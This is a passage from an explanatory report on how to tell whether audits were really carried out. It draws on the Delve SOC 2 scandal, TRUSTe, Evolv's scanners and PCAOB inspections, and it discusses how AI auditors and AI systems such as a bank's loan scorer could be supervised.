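In a later, more conciliatory statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet those standards, offering free repeat audits and halting all automation that touched the auditors' work. One would expect these steps if the accusations were true, but an innocent company losing customers might take them too.

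Kaushik also said the evidence pointed to a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, and that the post took data out of context. If so, the attacker may have broken the law and had a motive to exaggerate. But Delve doesn't say the leaked drafts are forgeries. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik had told customers in December that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports.

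DeepDelver is anonymous, so their motives are hard to judge. But the post includes damaging admissions, such as that DeepDelver's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when customers relied on them. Someone inventing a story would have little reason to include these.

Investors and customers acted before anyone had ruled on the facts. Y Combinator removed Delve from its list of companies, and Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, deleted posts about it and later restored one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a university's summary of a TechCrunch report. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. None of this proves fraud, since an investor may leave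 just to protect its reputation.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes instructions that the AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 rules, issued in May 2026 to accountants who review other firms' work. Under these instructions, engagements break professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client. The article supports DeepDelver's view of what identical reports would mean, but it doesn't name Delve or any audit firm, so it doesn't support the claim that these auditors did no work.

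In the same month, Chio (2026) noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven. Chio runs a company that checks vendors' risks and would gain if buyers stopped trusting SOC 2 reports, which makes the caveat more credible.

Even if every allegation is true, Delve's customers may still have good security. Scape, one of those customers, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be right, but a report from an auditor who didn't examine the controls would be no evidence for it.

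### Why so few people noticed

Everyone involved could gain if a software company passes its audit quickly. The company often needs a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract, so each month of waiting costs it sales. The seller of compliance software attracts customers by promising speed. An audit firm that accepts the software's output can sign many reports cheaply, and a strict one may lose the seller's referrals. The large customer's purchasing staff need a report on file, and rejecting it would delay a purchase their colleagues want.

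The low prices were a clue that the work might not have been done. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then agreed to $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into the company's systems. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company accepted, and says it received only an automated scan. When DeepDelver approached an audit firm directly, a director offered both audits for less than $2,000.

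DeepDelver describes some relying parties who never opened the report. A Delve customer could also publish a page listing its security measures as soon as it logged in to the platform, before doing any compliance work, and use the page to win contracts. Other buyers asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, which the company could not honestly supply, and it lost several deals as a result. These buyers could check the report without knowing how the auditor worked, by asking for something that would exist if the report were true.

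Hundreds of companies also accepted ready-made evidence without objecting. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, takes this as a sign of how far the market has put speed ahead of working controls (*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). IANS warns that the companies, as well as Delve, could be liable if the certifications turn out to be flawed, so the companies may have misjudged their own interests.

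The Journal of Accountancy published *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) on 1 February, more than a month before DeepDelver's post. The article warned accountants that accepting unrealistic deadlines, or referrals from a platform that promises clients a favourable outcome, could call their independence into question. But the purchasing staff who receive the reports are unlikely to see a warning in a professional journal.

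### TRUSTe's privacy seal

Relying parties can also be misled when the certifier exists, follows its own rules and forges nothing. TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal to show that their privacy practices met its requirements. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested how reliable the seal was, using 2006 data on about half a million popular websites.

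The data came from SiteAdvisor, a service that gave each website a new email address to see whether spam followed, and downloaded the site's programs to look for spyware. About 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal failed these checks, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to send spam or distribute spyware.

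The seal attracted bad websites rather than making websites worse. Edelman explains that a site that plans to abuse its visitors' trust has the most to gain from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep such sites out. This differs from Akerlof's market for used cars, where the good sellers leave. Edelman also found that TRUSTe had received more than 3,000 complaints over about three years and, by its own records, had not revoked a seal or required a change in response to any of them.

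One reason for caution is that Edelman advised SiteAdvisor, though its automated checks left little room for favouritism. Another is that the seal covered privacy practices, not spyware, so a site could meet TRUSTe's criteria and still fail SiteAdvisor's. But few visitors would have read those criteria, and most probably took the seal as a general sign of honesty. Nearly 95% of the sites with a seal passed SiteAdvisor's checks, so the seal was only a weak warning sign.

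TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Visitors to a certified website could not have discovered this from the seal, which looked the same whether or not the yearly check had taken place. If the seal had linked to the date and scope of the last review, visitors could have seen any missed checks, unless TRUSTe lied about the dates.

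### Evolv's weapons scanners

An outside organisation tested Evolv Technology's scanners, but the public saw only the more favourable results. Evolv sells the scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. People walk through them without emptying their pockets, and the software, which Evolv markets as AI, is meant to distinguish weapons from harmless objects such as keys.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner. The centre rated it highly in a public report, which Evolv used in marketing. IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, obtained a fuller, private version of the report through a public records request and shared it with the BBC. In 2022 the BBC reported that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. IPVM also reported that Evolv had helped edit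 the public version.

With so few walk-throughs, the true rate of missed knives could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. Even 22% would matter to a school. Evolv defended the omission by saying that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. That is a good reason to conceal which knives get through and how to carry them, but not to let a school believe that the scanner reliably finds knives, especially since Evolv could have shown each buyer the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

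In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a student carried a seven-inch knife through a school's scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. When the school made the scanner more sensitive, half of its alarms were false. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement required it to let some schools cancel their contracts and forbids it to misrepresent test results or how well the scanners work. The case was about Evolv's advertising, so it doesn't show that the research centre tested badly.

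A client can also misdescribe an outside test. In 2024 the BBC reported that Evolv had withdrawn a claim that a British government security agency had tested its scanner. A private laboratory had done the test, using the agency's standard. The simplest defence is to ask the named tester. Auditors have reason to answer truthfully, at least in finance. In *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's accounting staff warned in 2023 that an audit firm could face liability for fraud in some circumstances if its client misrepresents what the firm did.

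### Signs that can be checked from outside

The cases suggest seven signs the bank could look for in the loan scorer's audit. Each has an innocent explanation, so none proves that the auditor skipped the work.

| Sign | How the bank can check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording across clients | Compare the auditor's reports on two or three vendors | The same criteria lead to the same list of controls and the same test steps |
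| No failures ever reported | Ask how many of the firm's last 50 reports contained an exception | Clients fix faults before the final report, or keep bad reports to themselves |
| Too little time for the work | Compare the date of the opinion with the period and the tests it covers | Software collects records throughout the period and can score 500 applications in minutes |
| Untraceable signatory | Look up the firm and the person in licence and company registers | Small firms use virtual offices, and some trade through a foreign parent company |
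| A summary without the full report | Ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement | The report contains security details or a third party's secrets |
| The seller chose the auditor | Ask who introduced the firm and how much of its income comes through the seller | The auditor knows the seller's software, and the client was free to choose another firm |
| A conclusion wider than the tests | Match every claim in the opinion to a test in the report | Somebody copied the scope from an earlier draft |

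When the bank compares reports, it should skip the descriptions and read the results. Two honest reports can both say that the auditor "inspected a sample of user accounts", but the sample sizes, dates and exceptions should differ. AICPA's guidance advises reviewers to compare several reports, often about five, because a single report is often not enough to reveal the problem. A bank with many vendors probably already has several reports by the same auditor on file.

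A record of no failed audits is weak evidence that any one client is sound, as is a pass from an auditor who passes nearly everyone. DeepDelver says Delve told customers, as a selling point, that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. This will reassure a buyer who wants a quick pass, but anyone relying on the audit should want to know what the auditors would have failed.

An auditor can't know in June whether a control will keep working until September, so an opinion signed in June that covers the period through September is wrong whatever method the firm used. An opinion signed the day after the period ends is suspicious, but not necessarily wrong. For an AI test, the bank should ask about the work that needs people, such as interviews or deciding whether an unclear answer counts as a failure.

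The bank can look up an American accountant's licence in CPAverify, a free database. The tax authority, the SEC and the regulator of listed companies' auditors also use it, according to *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* by NASBA, the association of the state boards that license accountants. The bank should also check that the licence belongs to the firm named on the cover. One leaked draft named one firm on the cover but, according to DeepDelver, gave another firm's licence number under the opinion. Licence registers are less useful for checking a bias tester, who usually needs no licence, so a missing entry means little. A company register may still show whether the firm trades. DeepDelver found that one audit firm's British company had reported no activity for years.

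The seller's influence matters even if the client formally chose the auditor. *SOC Engagements* (2026), a Journal of Accountancy ethics article on software sellers, says that any arrangement that limits accountants' control over scope, timing or evidence can threaten their independence. As IANS recommends, the bank can ask the auditor to confirm in writing that it designed and carried out its own tests. A dishonest auditor could sign that too, but would then have made a specific false statement to the bank.

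The word "certified" is a much weaker clue. Journal of Accountancy's *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (2026) points out that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Many honest companies advertise it as one, so the mistake suggests only that the writer may not have read the report.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but they are easy to overrate. Suppose 5% of the reports the bank receives describe work nobody did, and identical results appear in 90% of those and 10% of genuine reports. Finding identical results then raises the chance that nobody did the work from 5% to 32%. Suppose the opinion also came suspiciously fast, as happens with 60% of the false reports and 10% of the genuine ones. If the two signs were unrelated, the chance would rise to 74%. But they often have a common cause, because an honest auditor who uses compliance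 software may produce standardised reports quickly. If every genuine report with identical results also came quickly, the second sign would not raise the chance further.

To check whether the audit was done, the bank can pick one line of the report at random and ask the auditor for the record behind it. For the loan scorer, it could ask when the auditor scored the 212th application, what the two scores were and who reviewed the result. The auditor can remove the applicant's personal details and doesn't have to explain how it chose the sample. If the auditor did the work, it should be able to find the entry in its logs within a day or so. Otherwise it would have to invent one, and a check against the developer's own logs for that day could reveal the fabrication.

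## How regulators can inspect auditors in confidence

The bank can ask the loan scorer's auditor for one line of its logs, but the auditor may refuse, and the bank has no right to see the auditor's work for other clients. An inspector with legal powers can read the auditor's complete working papers for any client and keep them confidential. The United States has inspected the auditors of listed companies this way for more than twenty years. AI auditors rarely face similar inspections, though the European Union and several American states have adopted parts of this approach.

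### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its auditing standards are public, so anyone can read what evidence an auditor needs before signing an opinion. Each firm's manuals, software and sampling tools are private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a firm's method meets the standards, but the board's inspectors can. They inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer.

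Under the 2002 law and the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, an inspection has six steps:

1. The inspectors choose completed audits, mostly ones they consider risky and some at random. The firm has no say in the choice.
2. They read the working papers for the most difficult or important parts of each audit and interview the people who did the work.
3. If evidence seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply.
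4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to object. It can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review the final version.
5. The board publishes the deficiencies in individual audits. It identifies each client only by a letter and, in most cases, an industry.
6. The board holds back any criticism of the firm's quality control, meaning the systems the firm uses to train, supervise and check its auditors. It publishes this part only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months.

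The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows that a regulator can publish an auditor's failures without naming the client or revealing how the auditor normally chooses its samples. Three of the 64 Deloitte audits that inspectors reviewed had a serious deficiency. At "Issuer A", a company that sells everyday goods, Deloitte tested too small a sample of one business unit's revenue and tested no controls over the prices that some units used to record their sales.

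A serious deficiency, which the board lists in Part I.A of its report, means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. The client's accounts may still be correct, but inspectors often can't tell, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the client has published. A deficiency is also not a ruling that the auditor broke the law. Inspectors read only parts of some audits, so a report that lists no serious deficiencies doesn't show that all the firm's audits were sound.

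Inspectors applying the same idea to the loan scorer would find a deficiency if an auditor tested 50 applications when its protocol called for 500, even if the scorer treated everyone alike. They could go further than the PCAOB by running the missing 450 applications through a saved copy of the scorer to check whether the auditor's conclusion was right.

### What the inspectors have found

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 29% of audits in 2020, 34% in 2021 and 40% in 2022. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reports that the rate peaked at 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024. At eight mid-sized firms, the rate averaged about half of audits in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

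The four largest firms, known as the Big Four, do better. Their combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. The table gives the later figures for the six largest firms, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
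| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures don't show how many of a firm's audits are deficient, because inspectors deliberately pick audits that are likely to have problems. They also pick some at random, which gives a better estimate. Inspectors picked 12 Deloitte audits at random in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and none of the 24 had a serious deficiency. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and about 12% of all Deloitte's audits could still have one.

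Even so, nobody outside the firms would know about these faults without the inspections. The signed opinions that clients received looked the same whether or not the auditor had enough evidence.

### Whether inspection makes audits better

Inspection finds faults, but the stronger case for it is that auditors work more carefully when somebody may read their files. This is hard to test within the United States, because every auditor of a listed company is open to inspection. Foreign auditors provide a comparison, because some governments, including China's until 2022, did not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States.

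Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. The benefit appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

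Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, so the comparison is weaker than a random experiment. The measures are indirect too, since a warning that a client might fail is only a sign of a careful audit. But other studies, using different comparisons, point the same way:

- Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign*, clients, looked at companies in 55 countries whose shares were not listed in the United States. Their audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditor, even though the board had no authority over those audits.
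- DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticised a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to report more weak controls, including at companies whose accounts later proved wrong.
- Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, examined how share prices moved when companies announced unexpected profits or losses. Prices moved more once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors put more trust in the figures.

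The second and third results matter most for AI. An AI auditor that has to fix its method after an inspection will probably use the better method for every client. Relying parties can also gain confidence from an inspection without seeing the working papers.

### The KPMG case

Inspection works only if the firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will examine. In 2015, KPMG, which had done badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. People at the board later also leaked the plans for 2016 and 2017.

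In 2016, senior KPMG staff had colleagues go back over the working papers for some of the audits on the leaked list. KPMG had already signed its opinions on those audits, but auditors then had 45 days to finish assembling their files, so staff could still improve the papers before inspectors saw them. The scheme came out in early 2017, after a partner reported having been warned about an inspection. KPMG dismissed five partners, including the head of its US audit practice. In 2019 it admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million.

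The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams, including exams the SEC had ordered after an earlier case. Some auditors had altered the exam software to lower the pass mark, and a few passed with less than 25% of their answers correct. A known-answer test for AI auditors would need protection against both kinds of cheating.

KPMG took these risks because inspection results mattered to it, so the case is poor evidence that inspections are useless. But it shows that a firm's deficiency rate can fall without its audits getting better, and that inspections are vulnerable when inspectors hope to work for the firms they inspect.

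In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that cuts the time financial auditors have to complete their files after releasing a report from 45 days to 14. AI auditors could be made to close their files even earlier by lodging a hash of every working paper on the day they sign. They could still add papers afterwards, but an inspector would see which ones were new. An inspecting body can also wait until the last moment to list the audits it will inspect, and record everyone who opens the list.

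### The board's position in late 2026

The PCAOB still has all its legal powers, but it has come close to losing them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's adviser on procedure blocked the plan, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. An accountant is also challenging the board's funding, appointments and internal hearings as unconstitutional. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused in June 2026 to let the accountant sue anonymously. That ruling did not settle the constitutional questions.

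The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, according to NYSSCPA's *SEC Cuts PCAOB Funding by 9.4%*. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board approved a further cut in November, to $350 million for 2027. Enforcement has also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

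In these circumstances, the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8% has made some people suspicious. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, sets out the case in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and Kramer puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at 1 in 14,000. The board also dated Deloitte's and KPMG's reports 21 May 2026 but EY's 22 July, although all four firms' reports had carried the same date a year earlier. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. The board's chair is a retired EY partner, and so is the SEC official who can decide firms' appeals.

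Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence, also improved. At Deloitte, the numbers of risk-based and random picks were each the same in 2025 as in 2024, so a shift towards random picks can't explain its improvement. But regulators in other countries have not seen a similar improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022.

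The public can't settle the matter, because the law forbids the board to publish the drafts or the firms' objections. But a firm may show them to a client's audit committee, and Kramer recommends that committees ask to see them. A body that inspects AI auditors could avoid much of this suspicion, without revealing any client's secrets, by publishing how many proposed findings it dropped after the firm objected.

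The board also plans to change what it inspects. Its chair, Logothetis, argues in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that inspectors can't judge a whole firm well from a small, non-random set of audits. They would therefore look first at the firm's quality control and use individual audits to check how well it works. This is a reasonable aim, but the law keeps the quality control part of an inspection secret. Logothetis says the board does not intend to make its reports less open.

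The PCAOB's new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December. The SEC approved amendments to it in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB,'*). In June, the PCAOB had proposed removing a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

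### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union makes auditors publish more instead of sending inspectors to read their files. Its Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers duties such as handling reports of illegal content and assessing and reducing risks to children or elections.

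For each duty, the auditor must disclose the criteria, procedures, evidence and conclusion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The report must also state the threshold below which the auditor ignores errors. With a 5% threshold, for example, a platform that receives 10 million reports of illegal content could mishandle 400,000 of them and still get a positive conclusion. The auditor must also declare its interests and attach its contract with the platform.

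The platform has three months to publish the report. It can remove confidential passages from the public version, but it must send the complete version to the European Commission and a national regulator and explain each removal.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the auditing, though the consultancy FTI audited X and the start-up Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The reports are long and go through the duties one by one, so a reader can often see what the auditor did. They are least informative about how recommendation algorithms behave, where, as Brown wrote, the firms had few agreed criteria. Auditors sometimes declined to reach a conclusion on a duty because the Commission was already investigating it. A single negative conclusion also makes the whole opinion negative, so the overall opinion doesn't distinguish one failure from several.

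Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in "Taming the Few", a 2021 paper on the draft law, that auditors who depend on platforms for their income might come to serve the platforms' interests. The Commission runs its own investigations instead of relying on the audits alone. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, all within the scope of the yearly audits.

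The Commission can demand information from a platform's auditor when it suspects the platform has broken the law. But nobody licenses these auditors or regularly reads their working papers. A published description of a procedure is useful only if the auditor followed it, and under this law outsiders mostly have to trust that the auditor did.

### Supervision of assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives regulators real power over outside assessors but requires few developers to use one. The assessors are called notified bodies. In each member state, a notifying authority examines, approves and monitors them, sometimes through the national accreditation body. The authority can demand all the relevant documents, including the developer's, and must keep them confidential. If an assessor falls short, the authority can restrict or withdraw its approval. The Commission can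 also intervene if it doubts an assessor's competence.

These assessors would probably never examine the loan scorer. The Act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it lets their developers check their own compliance, as it does for hiring tools. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and only if the developer hasn't fully applied official standards. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, generally goes through that product's assessment.

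The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to follow a year later, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026 delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From December 2027, the loan scorer will need the CE mark, which shows compliance with EU rules. The bank can't infer from the mark that anyone outside the developer has tested the scorer.

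### Proposals for supervising AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could punish auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, insurers and donors to pay for studies of audit quality and publish the results. These studies could begin before any law passes.

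Hiding the identity of audited companies would be harder for an inspector of AI auditors than it is for the PCAOB. Readers of a PCAOB report can rarely identify "Issuer A" because thousands of companies are listed in the United States. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so most readers could guess which one "Developer A" was. The inspector could combine findings from several audits, or the law could require developers to accept being named.

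American states have started with rules on who may audit and what developers must submit to. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes three new laws or sets of laws:

- **Illinois** has enacted SB 315. The audits it requires are yearly, and the law also has rules on access, on keeping the results and on publishing them.
- **California** will have a public register of AI auditors under AB 1405, and nobody outside the register may offer or carry out an AI audit. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to write standards for the auditors.
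- **Virginia**'s study of licensing could lead to a bill in early 2027.

A register can keep out some unqualified firms and lets the state expel bad ones, but the state will seldom learn which firms are bad unless somebody reads their working papers. California could require registered auditors to open their files to inspectors, much as American accounting firms must do to audit listed companies.

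### Liability for negligent auditors

Lawsuits could partly replace inspections. An auditor that might have to pay damages for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them, and a court can order it to hand over working papers that it would never show a customer. But the people who rely on an audit often can't sue.

The best-known American case resembles the bank's situation. In the 1920s the accounting firm Touche approved a rubber importer's accounts and gave the importer 32 signed copies, knowing it would show them to lenders. The accounts were badly wrong, and a lender called Ultramares lost its money and sued. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that Touche did not owe damages for carelessness to a lender that had not hired it, though the lender could still sue for fraud. The court feared a single mistake could otherwise make an accountant liable to an unlimited number of people.

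Many American courts have since allowed claims by a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on its work. The bank can improve its position by asking the auditor for a signed letter that names the bank and permits it to rely on the report. If the auditor refuses, the bank should assume it will bear any loss itself.

Liability alone may still not deter firms from doing shallow audits. In the earlier example, a shallow audit cost £80,000 less than a thorough one. If it raises the firm's chance of losing a lawsuit by two percentage points, the firm still saves money on average unless the damages would exceed £4 million. Many small firms couldn't pay that much, so a law that relies on liability should also require them to carry insurance. Inspection can deter firms with a smaller penalty. If inspectors examine one audit in ten and always recognise skipped work, a penalty above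 £800,000 is enough, and losing a licence could easily cost a firm that much.

### Finding inspectors and keeping them independent

An inspector has to understand the work at least as well as the person who did it. In 2025 Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said its inspections needed at least 480 experienced staff, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). Few governments could hire even a fraction of that many AI specialists, because AI companies compete for the same people. In New York City, the agency responsible for checking published hiring audits failed to do so because it lacked the skills.

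The shortage of skilled inspectors is less serious than it looks. Audits of the most advanced models need rare skills, but there are so few that a small team could read every one. A competent statistician can learn to check audits of lending and hiring tools. These may run into the thousands, but inspectors need to read only a sample, and software could search the rest for warning signs such as identical results.

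Hiring from the industry would fill the posts faster, but it would also raise the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Logothetis rightly sees four decades in the audit profession as a qualification for leading the PCAOB, but the chair spent those decades at a firm whose inspection results the board now approves. Staff who moved in the other direction, from the PCAOB to KPMG, took the board's confidential information with them.

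A new body can limit both risks with rules that cost little. It could require inspectors to stay out of any case involving a former employer and to wait a year or two before joining a firm they have inspected. It could also publish who stepped aside from which decision. A levy like the PCAOB's could fund the body, though the recent cuts show that whoever approves the budget can still weaken the inspections.

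### Legal protection for companies that buy audits

Some proposals, such as Fathom's plan for voluntary testing, would protect developers from lawsuits if they are audited. This could persuade more developers to open their systems to auditors, but it could also make a weak audit more valuable to them than a good one.

Suppose the developer of the loan scorer expects to pay £1 million in discrimination claims unless it spends £300,000 on fixing the scorer. Without immunity, it would fix the scorer. Now suppose a clean report from any licensed auditor blocks such claims. A strict auditor charges £100,000 and insists on the fix, while a lenient one charges £20,000 and passes the scorer as it is. The developer saves £380,000 by choosing the lenient auditor. Women who apply for loans are then worse off than if there had been no audit, because the scorer is still unfair and they can no longer sue.

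Legislators could reduce this danger by protecting a developer only against claims about matters that the auditor tested. The developer could lose that protection if a claimant shows that the audit was inadequate, or if an inspector finds that the auditor lacked the evidence for its opinion. Developers might then have to pay for an auditor's hidden mistakes, but they are better placed to bear that risk than loan applicants are, because they choose the auditor, can ask for its inspection record and can sue it for breach of contract.

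By contrast, Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that would protect auditors and safety researchers who work in good faith. An auditor would qualify only by following established best practice, and the law would have to ensure that injured people still had someone to sue. For a firm with a secret method, the best-practice condition means little unless an inspector can read the method and confirm that the firm used it.
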